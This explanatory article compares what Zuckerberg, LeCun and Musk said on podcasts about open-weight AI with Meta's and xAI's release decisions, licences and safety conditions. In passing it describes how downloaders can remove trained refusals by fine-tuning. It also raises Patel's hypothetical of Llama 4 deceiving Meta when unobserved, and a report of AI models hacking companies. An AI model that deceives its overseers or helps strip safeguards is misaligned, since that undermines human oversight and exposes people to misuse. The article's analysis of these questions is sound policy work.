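# What Meta's and xAI's Leaders Said on Podcasts about Open Weights and AI Risk, and What Their Companies Did

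## What are open weights, who made these statements, and how can they be tested?

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model can continue a piece of text usefully. A model is closed if the company that trained it keeps the file on its own servers and lets outsiders use the model only through an app or a paid interface. The company can instead post the file online for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes the model open-weight. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally keep their most advanced models closed, as Nolan notes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took a different approach with its open-weight Llama family, launched in February 2023.

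People have long disagreed about whether companies should publish frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, discussed this question and the dangers of AI on podcasts between 2019 and 2026. They also talked about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and Musk gave odds of catastrophe (known in the field as "p(doom)"). Their companies had to decide what to publish and what to hold back for each model, so readers can compare much of what the three men said with what their companies did.

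### What changes when the weights are public

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from the day Llama 3 came out in April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel described a useful test case, a model that can look at someone's Petri dish, explain why the smallpox sample in it didn't grow and suggest what to change. He thought the models of the day were very far from this. A developer would not want its model to give strangers this help, so it would add safeguards. It could fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, until the model declines questions about growing smallpox. It could also add safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that checks each question before the model receives it.

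If the model is closed, both kinds of safeguard stay in force, because every question passes through the developer's machines. If the weights are public, the downloaded file doesn't include the filter. It does include the trained refusals, but whoever downloads it can remove them by fine-tuning the model. Patel raised this with Zuckerberg and called the safety training "often superficial on top of these capabilities". Zuckerberg replied "That's true". He expected most people to use the model as it comes and some people acting in bad faith to remove the protections. He also mentioned an earlier safeguard, keeping certain knowledge out of the training.

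Fine-tuning is also the main reason developers want the weights. Meta allows them to adapt Llama to languages beyond those it officially supports, and a law firm could train its own specialised version and own the result. Someone trying to grow smallpox could use the same technique, and a company that publishes the weights can't restrict them to the law firm. When Meta published the weights of its Muse Spark model in October 2026, it said it had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but gives no figure for how well they hold up after users fine-tune the model.

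The claim that anyone can run an open-weight model needs some qualification for one as large as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's example of a home installation uses two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. CNA notes in *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* that running such models at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise. But users don't need to own the hardware, because several companies rent out access to the model.

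### Why nobody can take a model back

Meta offered the first LLaMA, in 2023, only to researchers who applied for access, but within weeks the full model had leaked and was spreading through 4chan and various AI communities. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Meta filed takedown requests against sites that posted it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to contain the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

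A company can shut down a service that runs on its own machines. In November 2022, Meta put up a demo of Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, which cited papers that didn't exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. Meta can't do the same with a file on thousands of other people's disks. Its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires a user who breaks the terms to delete the model once Meta terminates the agreement, but Meta has to rely on the user to delete it, and people intent on misuse are the least likely to comply.

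A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. For example, Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, the company's first without open weights according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, and published an open-weight version on 15 October. The time between a model's launch as a product and the publication of its weights is called the release lag. But a company cannot withdraw weights it has already published; it can only withhold those of its next model. A promise to withhold a dangerous model is therefore useful only if the company checks for the danger before it publishes the weights.

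### Llama's licence and open source in the strict sense

Zuckerberg calls Llama "open source". Strictly, the phrase means software under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6). In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, a response to Llama 2, the organisation accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

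The Llama 4 licence shows what the conditions are. Meta grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, and then narrows it:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". The count happens once, at release, so the clause catches companies that are already giants and spares a start-up that grows into one. Meta had the same clause in the Llama 3.2 licence.
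- Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses it to build and distribute another AI model must begin that model's name with "Llama".
- Users must follow a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 model (one that handles images as well as text, for instance) from people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there, though they may use products that others build with it.

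A later statement, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, says the Llama 3 licences fail points 5 and 6 as well as "freedom 0", the freedom to use a program for any purpose. According to Goldman, Clegg answered that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would fit the definition, and that nobody owns "these two English words". That is a fair reply to people who also want Meta to release its training data, which hardly any developer of a strong model does, but it doesn't answer the objection to the licence. The Initiative said explicitly that Llama fails the older definition for ordinary software, regardless of the newer one for AI.

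Meta has since dropped the restrictions for Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) records that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Amanda Brock of the advocacy group OpenUK, whom Saini quotes in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026), called this "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", but noted that Meta did not release the training data and code. Two months later, Meta returned to its own licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing.

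Zuckerberg's promises to "open-source" a model, then, should fairly be read as promises to release its weights on Meta's terms. Meta keeps such a promise if it releases the model under a Llama licence, even though that licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

### The three men and their power over releases

Zuckerberg founded Meta and runs it. He owns 13% of the company but holds 61% of the votes, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). The decision on Llama 2 in the summer of 2023 shows how he uses that control. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's research group FAIR, wanted to publish the weights widely. Other executives worried about legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking, and about how Meta would charge for something it had given away.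 Zuckerberg heard all sides and then, as LeCun told Goldman, said "Okay, we're just going to do it."

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. Zuckerberg had picked him in 2013 to set up FAIR, and LeCun's first question about the job was whether the company would open-source its work. He had the standing to argue for a release but, by his own account, could not order one, so his remarks about what Meta will do are weaker commitments than the same remarks from Zuckerberg.

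Musk founded xAI in 2023 and heads it, so like Zuckerberg, he speaks about his company's plans as its leader. He had earlier helped found OpenAI as an open-source laboratory.

Zuckerberg has announced one limit on his own discretion. In August 2026, he said Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). This is a weaker power than approving each release.

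The table lists the main interviews and gives an exact date for the second of Zuckerberg's two conversations with Patel. An archive at Marquette University lists that conversation as Zuckerberg and Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025).

| Date | Speaker and podcast | The company at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | LeCun, Lex Fridman Podcast | Facebook, not yet renamed Meta, used AI mostly behind the scenes, in research, recommendations and content moderation |
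| Late 2023 | Musk, Lex Fridman Podcast | xAI was in its first year, and Fridman had already tried out a question on Grok |
| March 2024 | LeCun, Lex Fridman Podcast | Llama 2 had been public since July 2023, and Zuckerberg had just moved FAIR closer to the product teams |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg, Dwarkesh Podcast | Meta published two Llama 3 models that day and was still training the largest, with 405 billion parameters |
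| 29 April 2025 | Zuckerberg, Dwarkesh Podcast | Two Llama 4 models were out; the largest, Behemoth, was still to come |
| 2026 | Musk, Dwarkesh Podcast | xAI had open-sourced a version of Grok by late 2024 |

Transcripts of such conversations can contain errors. Fridman warns of them in *Transcript for Elon Musk*, which quotes Musk as saying that China is "not inquisitive" where he must have meant "acquisitive". Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* is "lightly edited for clarity".

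### How to test a statement

People on podcasts hedge, change the subject and think aloud. Breaking a statement into a trigger (what has to happen), a promised action and a date makes it easier to compare with what the speaker's company did.

Suppose the head of an invented company, Norvane, says in March 2025: "If one of our models can break into a company's network with no human help, we'll keep its weights private until we've fixed that." The trigger is a capability that testers can check. The action is to withhold the weights until a fix exists. He sets no end date, so the promise covers every model from that day on. The evidence for testing the promise would include Norvane's releases, its safety framework (a company's written policy on dangerous capabilities and its planned responses to them) and its system cards (developers' published reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards).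 The test can lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What the record would have to show in Norvane's case |
| --- | --- |
| Borne out | A model breaks into a test network unaided; Norvane withholds the weights and gives this as the reason |
| Contradicted | A model does the same, and Norvane publishes the weights without a fix |
| Outcome as stated but for another reason | Norvane withholds the weights, but its executives explain to investors that they want to sell access |
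| Too vague to test | Not this statement, but it would apply if he had only said "we'd be careful with anything really dangerous" |
| Not yet due | No Norvane model has shown the ability so far |

If a company never runs the break-in test, it will never see the trigger, and its promise can stay "not yet due" through any number of releases. So it matters who does the testing and whether they publish the results. Real statements are also rarely as precise as Norvane's. Zuckerberg's test for withholding a model, for instance, depends on whether Meta can "mitigate" the harmful behaviour it finds, so applying it depends largely on what counts as mitigation.

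Even when a company does what it said it would do, that may prove little about its motive. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Norvane cares about the danger and that it cares only about revenue. If it cares about the danger, it will withhold the model with a probability of, say, 95%. If it cares only about revenue, and selling access is more profitable than publishing, it will withhold the model with a probability of perhaps 90%. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the model withheld should then put the probability that Norvane cares about the danger at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, which is hardly more than before. If publishing were more profitable instead, a company that cares only about revenue might withhold the model just 10% of the time. The same observation would then raise the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. These numbers are made up, but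 the two results differ only because withholding the model was the more profitable choice in the first case and the less profitable one in the second.

The same reasoning applies to openness. In spring 2024, Zuckerberg told Patel that publishing would be good for the community "and also good for us". That July, he wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as it would for companies that sell access to their models. A year later, in Patel's second interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said, "We build what we want, and then we open-source it". Meta was going to build Llama for its own products anyway, and giving it away cost little. The Llama releases therefore fit a belief in openness and an ordinary business calculation about equally well. Only a decision that went against Meta's business interests would distinguish them.

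## When did Zuckerberg say Meta would stop releasing its models?

Zuckerberg never named a date when Meta would stop publishing weights, or a specific model ability that would make it stop. In his first interview with Patel, on 18 April 2024, he said Meta would withhold a model if it thought publishing it would be irresponsible, and might withhold one if publishing no longer helped the company. When he talked to Patel again a year later, for more than an hour, he gave no safety reason for stopping.

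### From superintelligence to a "qualitative change"

As early as June 2023, when Meta had released only the first version of LLaMA, Zuckerberg told Fridman that being open about its current models did not commit Meta to publishing everything it built later. He said Meta would have to think much harder about publishing if it got close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta had not decided what it would do then, but he thought there was a good chance that openness would still be right.

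He also distinguished intelligence from autonomy, arguing that a very intelligent system could remain a tool, while a simple one that spreads and acts by itself, like a virus, can do a lot of harm. He wanted people to work out how to govern autonomy before they built systems that make many decisions on their own.

In April 2024, he repeated the reservation to Patel: "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said that nobody should be dogmatic about this and that Meta would look at each release. He was strongly inclined to publish, but said Meta wouldn't do so if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that publishing would be irresponsible.

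Under that statement, Meta would stop releasing its models only if two conditions were both met. The model must be able to do a new kind of thing, which testers could establish, at least in principle. Meta must also feel that releasing the model would be irresponsible, but Zuckerberg gave no standard for judging that. He could therefore see a dramatic change in a model, decide that releasing it was responsible anyway, and still keep his word.

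### The mitigation condition

Patel asked what Meta might see while training Llama 4 or Llama 5 that would make Zuckerberg unsure about open-sourcing it. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and that's okay as long as the company can mitigate it. Llama 2, for instance, had learned enough about the world to answer questions that could help people commit violence, and Meta had spent a lot of time trying to prevent that. For him, the question was less which behaviours a model would show than "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that".

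Under this mitigation condition, Meta withholds a model if it shows harmful behaviour that Meta cannot mitigate. Zuckerberg preferred this to a list of forbidden behaviours because he thought a model can be good or bad in too many ways to list up front. For its social networks, Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built AI systems to detect them. He expected that people would eventually be able to categorise the harms of AI models similarly. His preference has some merit, because a company that bans a named ability outright may withhold a useful model whose dangers it could have handled.

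But the comparison with social media doesn't work for open weights. If someone posts incitement on Facebook, the post is on Meta's servers, where Meta can find and remove it. If Meta misses the post, it can improve its detection. But Meta never sees what someone asks a downloaded copy of Llama, and it can't improve the safeguards in that copy.

If Meta has trained the model in Patel's smallpox example to refuse such questions, whether Meta can publish it depends on what counts as mitigation.

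- If a safeguard only has to work in the model as Meta ships it, then Meta has mitigated the danger and can publish.
- If a safeguard has to survive fine-tuning, the trained refusals aren't enough. Meta would have to withhold the model, or build one that never learned the relevant biology and check that nobody could easily teach it.
- If defences outside the model count, such as other people's AI systems that help to detect or stop an attack, Meta could publish a model that it knows would help an attacker.

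Zuckerberg's remarks contain some support for all three. He described Meta's work on Llama 2 as mitigation, mentioned keeping some knowledge out of the training, and argued that widely available AI would keep bad actors in check. His example of this was hacking, where an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked how he knew that bioweapons work the same way. Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything is like that. He said a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI to balance them, and that this was something "we need to watch out for". He didn't say that Meta would withhold a model for this reason.

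Patel then raised the possibility that Llama 4 might lie to Meta because it thought nobody was watching, when billions of copies were about to be released. Zuckerberg replied that Meta was mostly seeing hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and he wondered how one would tell these from deception. The deception he worried about most was people generating misinformation and spreading it through networks like Meta's. That is a real problem, but Meta can fight it on its own servers, which it could not do with the danger Patel described.

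Zuckerberg said that in deciding whether to release a model, Meta would consider what it had observed in the model, what other people had observed and what it could mitigate. He was optimistic that Meta would be able to publish for the foreseeable future. He saw the outside researchers who study open models as part of the safety process, but they can contribute less to this decision than he implied, because most of them get a model only when its weights come out. Their work on Llama 3 can inform Meta's decision on Llama 4, but it can't reveal an ability that first appears in Llama 4, which is what a qualitative change would be.

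### Patel's request for written thresholds

Later in the interview, Patel said he wished Meta had a framework like those of other AI companies, which named concrete findings that would stop them from open-sourcing a model, or even from deploying it. If Meta wrote down its thresholds, he argued, the company would be ready and other people would know what to expect.

Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", but said that Meta focused more on the risks it could see today, such as models helping people commit violence or fraud. He guessed that these would remain the practical harms for the next generation of models and "maybe even the generation after that", and he didn't want to neglect them. Patel replied that Meta was a big company and could handle both, then changed the subject before Zuckerberg had accepted or refused the request.

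Zuckerberg had a point about priorities, since people were already committing fraud and Patel himself saw his smallpox case as a long way off. But Meta could keep working on fraud and also write down what would stop a release, as Patel had asked. The best time to do that is before Meta has a model that would meet those conditions. Once it has spent billions of dollars on a model that turns out to do something alarming, it has a strong incentive to decide that the problem is manageable.

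Zuckerberg's guess also roughly shows how far away he thought the danger was. The generation after next, counting from Llama 3, would be Llama 5. He thought a runaway loop, in which models rapidly make themselves smarter, was unlikely because chips and energy would limit it. So he probably expected several more releases before the risk condition mattered, which may be why he saw no hurry to make it precise. Meta later put a policy in writing.

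### "As long as it's helping us"

Patel also asked about money. He described a totally safe model that cost Meta $10 billion, which evaluators had tested and, "unlike in this case", had also been able to fine-tune, and asked whether Meta would open-source it. Zuckerberg answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." When Patel asked whether it would help, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to evaluate this as time went on.

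In his aside about the evaluators, Patel implied that the people who tested Llama 3 could not fine-tune it. This matters for the mitigation condition because testers who can't fine-tune a model can find out whether it refuses a dangerous request, but not how easily someone could remove the refusal. Zuckerberg didn't comment on the aside.

Zuckerberg did explain why publishing the models might pay. Meta doesn't give away the code for products like Instagram, but it has long given away infrastructure. Through the Open Compute Project, it published its designs for servers, network switches and data centres. The industry adopted them, suppliers produced more of the parts, prices fell, and by Zuckerberg's account Meta saved billions of dollars. He thought the same could happen with Llama. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, or a hundred billion or more. If outside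 developers made the models run 10% more efficiently, Meta would save $10 billion on a bill of $100 billion, as much as Patel's hypothetical model cost. And if other competitive models were available, Meta wouldn't be giving away much of an advantage.

Zuckerberg's other argument was that Apple and Google can tell Meta what it may offer on their phones, and he didn't want a handful of companies with closed models to have the same power over AI. This is mainly a reason for Meta to build its own model. It is a reason to publish the model only if other developers share his concern, choose Llama and make improvements that Meta can use. Zuckerberg thought they would. He also thought Meta's apps would be different enough from everyone else's that sharing the underlying model wouldn't matter.

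All of this depends on circumstances that could change. If Meta had a clear lead over its rivals, for example, it would be giving away much more. Zuckerberg himself raised the possibility that the model might become "more of the product itself". He said the decision would then be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be commoditising itself by letting anyone offer what it was trying to sell. He didn't think Meta was in that position in 2024, and he didn't say it would stop publishing if it ever was, only that the answer would be less obvious.

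Llama was already a product to a small extent. Meta had deals with nearly all the major cloud companies to offer Llama 2, and Zuckerberg told Patel that the licence restricted the largest companies because Meta wanted a share of the revenue if they resold the model. He expected this income to matter more as the models got bigger, though it wasn't Meta's main focus.

A few minutes before he set out these conditions, Zuckerberg had complained that investors couldn't understand why Meta would open-source its models and assumed that openness was a temporary phase before the company made things proprietary. He compared them to Romans before Augustus, who thought of peace as a short rest before the next attack. The comparison suggests that he saw openness as lasting. But his answer about the $10 billion model was closer to the investors' view, since he would keep models open only as long as doing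 so helped Meta.

### A year later, no risk condition

In the interview of 29 April 2025, Patel didn't ask what would make a model too dangerous to publish, and Zuckerberg didn't bring it up. Zuckerberg did say that when Meta was starting to push for open source, people in the industry had asked whether an open model could be "safe and trustworthy" and whether it could ever be competitive. He said Meta's teams had done a lot of the hard work of answering those questions.

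Zuckerberg spoke as if the question of safety had been settled. But experience with Llama 2 and Llama 3 could settle it only for models with similar abilities, and he had said in 2024 that Meta needed to look at each release. Still, this interview alone doesn't show that he had dropped his earlier condition. He didn't retract it, nobody asked him about it, and Meta had a written policy on dangerous models by then.

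Still, there were several natural occasions to mention it. Patel described a view common at other AI companies, that once AI can do software engineering and AI research, millions of copies could repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. Zuckerberg said he found this "pretty compelling". Meta was building coding and research agents to advance Llama, and he guessed that AI would write most of the code for this work within 12 to 18 months. He doubted that progress would be as fast as some people expected, because data centres, permits and power supplies take time. A model that can do AI research is a good candidate for the "qualitative change" he had talked about in 2024, but neither man brought up whether Meta would publish one.

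Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, would have been another occasion to stop. It had more than 2 trillion parameters, and Zuckerberg called it Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". The difficulty he saw in releasing it was how the average developer could use something so big. He thought the answer might be distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one.

He did discuss the security of distillation in some detail, but he focused on the danger to the developer. Someone who distils a model from another country might also pick up its values. Worse, the model might write code with hidden weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. Zuckerberg recommended security filters and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for bad behaviour. These measures protect people who use somebody else's model, but they don't help much against an attacker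 who uses Llama.

Zuckerberg gave only one circumstance in which Meta would have to "reevaluate the strategy", and it was commercial. If there were a lot of other great open models, developers might avoid Llama because of its licence. He didn't think this was happening. He said companies weren't turning Llama down over the clause about 700 million users, and the complaints came mostly from "open-source purists". Patel had asked whether the licence should be less onerous, so the obvious remedy would be to loosen it, and a reevaluation could easily make Meta more open.

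Patel also wondered whether Meta could stop building Llama if enough other companies published good models. Zuckerberg said he was "a little more worried" about that. He suspected that many of them were publishing only to compete with Meta and would stop if Meta did. His example was Android, which he thought had become increasingly closed because it had no open rival. If he believes this, withholding a model sacrifices more than the benefits of that one release, because other companies might close theirs too. That gives Meta an extra reason to judge a borderline model safe enough to release.

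In an interview with Stratechery the same week, Zuckerberg clarified two of the commercial conditions. He had talked to other companies about sharing the cost of training Llama, but nothing had come of it so far. He was planning for Meta to pay for everything, so he didn't make openness depend on their contributions. Meta was also launching a paid interface to Llama, but he didn't expect it to be very profitable. Meta earned more by using its chips for recommendations and advertising. In April 2025, then, he still didn't see the model as a product Meta would make its money from.

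### The risk condition comes back

Three months later, Zuckerberg wrote about his plans for superintelligence. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that it would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open-source". This combines his 2023 remarks about superintelligence with his 2024 remarks about mitigation. But being careful does not rule out publishing every model, so this is a weaker commitment than the one he made to Patel in 2024, when he said that Meta would not publish a model if it felt that doing so was irresponsible.

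In August 2026, Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of spreading AI widely. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, he objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can be safe. The essay also included the plan to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. This is the closest he has come to what Patel asked for more than two years earlier, because it requires Meta to have criteria and gives other people a say in them. Patel also wanted outsiders to know what to expect, which would require Meta to publish the criteria.

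The following month, Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast, "It's not that everything we do is open source either". He had said much the same to Patel in 2024. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he also criticised labs for training more advanced models and not releasing them. That criticism doesn't contradict the mitigation condition, since a company can release a model as a closed product without publishing its weights.

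The model also seems to have moved closer to being the product. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with Zuckerberg and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has a chapter that the podcast titled "Why the model is the product". Zuckerberg says in the interview that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", and Meta offers such an agent, called Muse, with a paid subscription for heavy users. By contrast, he compared the Llama of 2024 to server designs.

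### Which conditions could an outsider have checked?

| Condition | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- |
| A qualitative change makes publishing irresponsible (2024) | Partly. Testers can measure new abilities, but only Meta knows what it considers irresponsible |
| The model shows harm that Meta cannot mitigate (2024) | Only if Meta says what counts as mitigation and publishes its tests |
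| Publishing no longer helps Meta (2024) | Hardly. Most of the costs and benefits are inside the company |
| The model becomes the product (2024) | Largely. Prices, subscriptions and statements to investors are public, but he didn't say what Meta would do |
| Developers avoid Llama because of its licence (2025) | Partly. Usage is visible to some extent, but the reasons for it are harder to establish |
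| Meta is careful about open-sourcing superintelligence (July 2025) | No. Being careful is compatible with any decision |

The mitigation condition is easier to check when Meta publishes a model's weights. Outside researchers can then fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and see what it will help with. If it gives serious help with a bioweapon, they can show that the safeguards failed, though Meta could still reply that it was relying on other defences. If Meta withholds the weights, outsiders can't run this test and have to rely on what Meta tells them about the danger.

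If Meta published its test results along with the decision, they could also better judge whether it withheld the model for safety or business reasons.

The distinction Zuckerberg drew in 2023 between intelligence and autonomy could have led to a more useful threshold. Meta might have said, for instance, that it would not publish a model that can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. Testers can try this in a closed environment and report how often the model succeeds. In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which it built for agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of steps on its own. If he had set a limit on autonomy, anyone with a suitable computer could have tested Muse Glimmer against it.

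## Is open-weight AI safer, as Zuckerberg argued?

Zuckerberg's safety case for open weights is strongest in computer security, where an AI that finds a weakness can also help fix it. It is much weaker in biology, as he partly conceded to Patel in 2024. He has made five arguments, some in his two interviews with Patel and some in his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
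| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | An institution whose AI far outclasses everyone else's can do enormous harm. Publishing weights stops anyone from getting that far ahead | Concentrated AI is at least as dangerous as widespread AI, so Meta should spread it |
| Hardening | People repair shared software faster, because more of them can test it and everyone can install the fix. The same will happen with AI | Widely shared AI makes computer systems more secure |
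| Stronger defenders | An attacker with a weaker AI usually fails against a system that a stronger AI protects. Defenders will have the stronger AI | Most attempts to misuse open models will fail |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside researchers find faults that the developer missed, and they need the weights to do it | Publishing makes models safer |
| American standard | Models carry their makers' values, and the world will build on some open model | American companies should publish the best one |

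### Is concentrated AI as dangerous as widespread AI?

Zuckerberg agreed with Patel in 2024 that people can strip the safeguards out of an open model, and added that it would also be bad for one institution to have an AI far more powerful than everyone else's. He asked Patel to imagine a hacker who goes back in time a year or two, knowing all the security holes found since. That hacker could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI could probably do much the same. Zuckerberg said he worried more about an untrustworthy company or a hostile government having such an AI than about an AI system doing something bad.

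He may be right that concentration would be worse, but that doesn't answer Patel's objection. Someone who misuses an open model does the same damage either way. The risk of concentration is a reason to publish a model only if publishing prevents concentration and nothing less risky would.

A company can keep a model to itself, sell access to it or publish the weights, and Zuckerberg tends to leave out the second option. In the 2026 essay, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives that person an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today. But everyone could have such a lawyer through an app while the company kept the weights. Published weights add independence, since no company can then cut users off, raise the price or read their questions. This matters a lot to people who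 don't trust any of the companies. But while several companies compete to sell access to closed models, no single institution is far ahead of everyone else. Zuckerberg himself writes that the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Publishing a model's weights also leaves a large inequality in place, because some people have far more computing power to run and improve the model. In 2024, Patel asked whether a country with a lot of computing power, such as Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates, could turn Llama 4 into something much smarter. Zuckerberg expected some of this to happen, but thought a model's architecture limited how much anyone could improve it before the next generation came out.

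By 2026, he was worried about a more extreme version. He writes in Meta's essay that a self-improving AI could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. A lab with 2% of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200%, against 98% for everyone else combined. Publishing weights could help other labs keep up but wouldn't give them the same rate of improvement. Zuckerberg's own remedies are for several labs to reach this stage at around the same time, and for companies to devote most of their computing power to goals people have chosen.

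All of this assumes that an AI agent does what its user wants. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, criticized the essay in Fortune (2026). He noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. If nobody can, giving everyone an agent produces many uncontrolled agents, which won't necessarily keep each other in check. Aguirre's objection applies to closed models too, and he wanted governments to bring about a pause.

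Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers must have solved the problem of making agents follow their users' goals. But wide adoption only shows that people trust the agents. An agent could earn that trust by handling recipes and calendars well, then fail the first time it controls something important.

### Does sharing AI help defenders more than attackers?

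Zuckerberg's hardening argument starts from open-source software. He told Patel in 2024 that more people can inspect a shared program and try to break it, and that the improvements reach banks, hospitals and governments instead of staying in one company's products. In the 2026 essay, he applies this to AI that is very good at finding security holes. He argues that a person who alone had such AI could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had it, they would use it to make their systems more secure than they are today. He adds that companies handling security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

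The comparison with open-source software works better for the programs an AI checks than for the AI itself. A programmer can read an open program's source code and correct the faulty line. Nobody can read billions of weights like that, and downloaded copies don't update themselves. So publishing a model does less to get its flaws fixed than publishing a program does. But an open model can help a small company find security holes in its own software without paying anyone or showing anyone its code.

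With open weights, though, an attacker can use the same model on the same software, so Zuckerberg's claim that a weaker AI will fail against a stronger one doesn't settle the question. In 2026, he said defenders would still be ahead because they will have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. The police and the military may well have more computing power than criminals, but a small hospital may have less than the gang attacking it. Defenders can have a more advanced model only if attackers can't download it, so this argument works best if the strongest models stay closed, at least for a while.

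Zuckerberg also drew on Meta's experience with election interference. When Meta blocks one technique, foreign governments learn from it and try another, but he thought in 2024 that Meta was winning this arms race. That is some evidence that a well-funded defender can keep up with a skilled attacker. But few of the people who would face a misused open model control the whole network, as Meta does.

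How long a head start a closed model gives defenders depends on how far behind open models are. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, puts open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates of six to twelve months. Meta published an open version of Muse Spark about six months after it launched the closed one. These figures are for models in general, and the lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be shorter or longer.

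Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same program. On 1 January, the program's maker uses a new closed model to find a serious hole in it and sends out a fix. Hospitals are slow to install the fix, and the number still exposed halves at regular intervals, measured in months. Attackers can't find the hole until an equally good open model comes out. The table shows how many hospitals are still exposed on that day.

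| Time for half of the exposed hospitals to install the fix | Open model 2 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 250 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 months | 630 | 250 | 63 |
| 6 months | 794 | 500 | 250 |
| 12 months | 891 | 707 | 500 |

A six-month head start protects nearly all hospitals if they install fixes quickly, but if only half have installed them after a year, even a twelve-month head start leaves the other half exposed.

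This seems to count against publishing the weights on 1 January, because attackers could start attacking all 1,000 hospitals at once. But Zuckerberg could reply that hospitals with their own copy of the model would install fixes faster. To compare the two policies, we can add up the time each hospital remains exposed after attackers get the model. If half of the hospitals still exposed install the fix every *h* months, an exposed hospital stays exposed for another *h*/ln 2 months on average, or about 1.44*h*.

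If the number of exposed hospitals halves every six months, a six-month head start leaves 500 of the 1,000 exposed for another 8.7 months on average, or about 4,300 hospital-months in total. If the developer publishes at once, the total is 1,000 × 1.44*h*, where *h* is the new halving time in months. That total is lower only if *h* is below three, so immediate publication is safer in this case only if it makes hospitals protect themselves more than twice as fast. A halving time of three months would have to fall to about three weeks, while one of twelve months would only have to fall to eight and a half months.

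The slower repairs are now, therefore, the less immediate publication needs to speed them up. This supports Zuckerberg's point about the many neglected systems that no large company looks after, but only if people who rarely install fixes now would start doing so once they had a better AI. Some hospitals may be slow for other reasons, such as old machines that they can't switch off.

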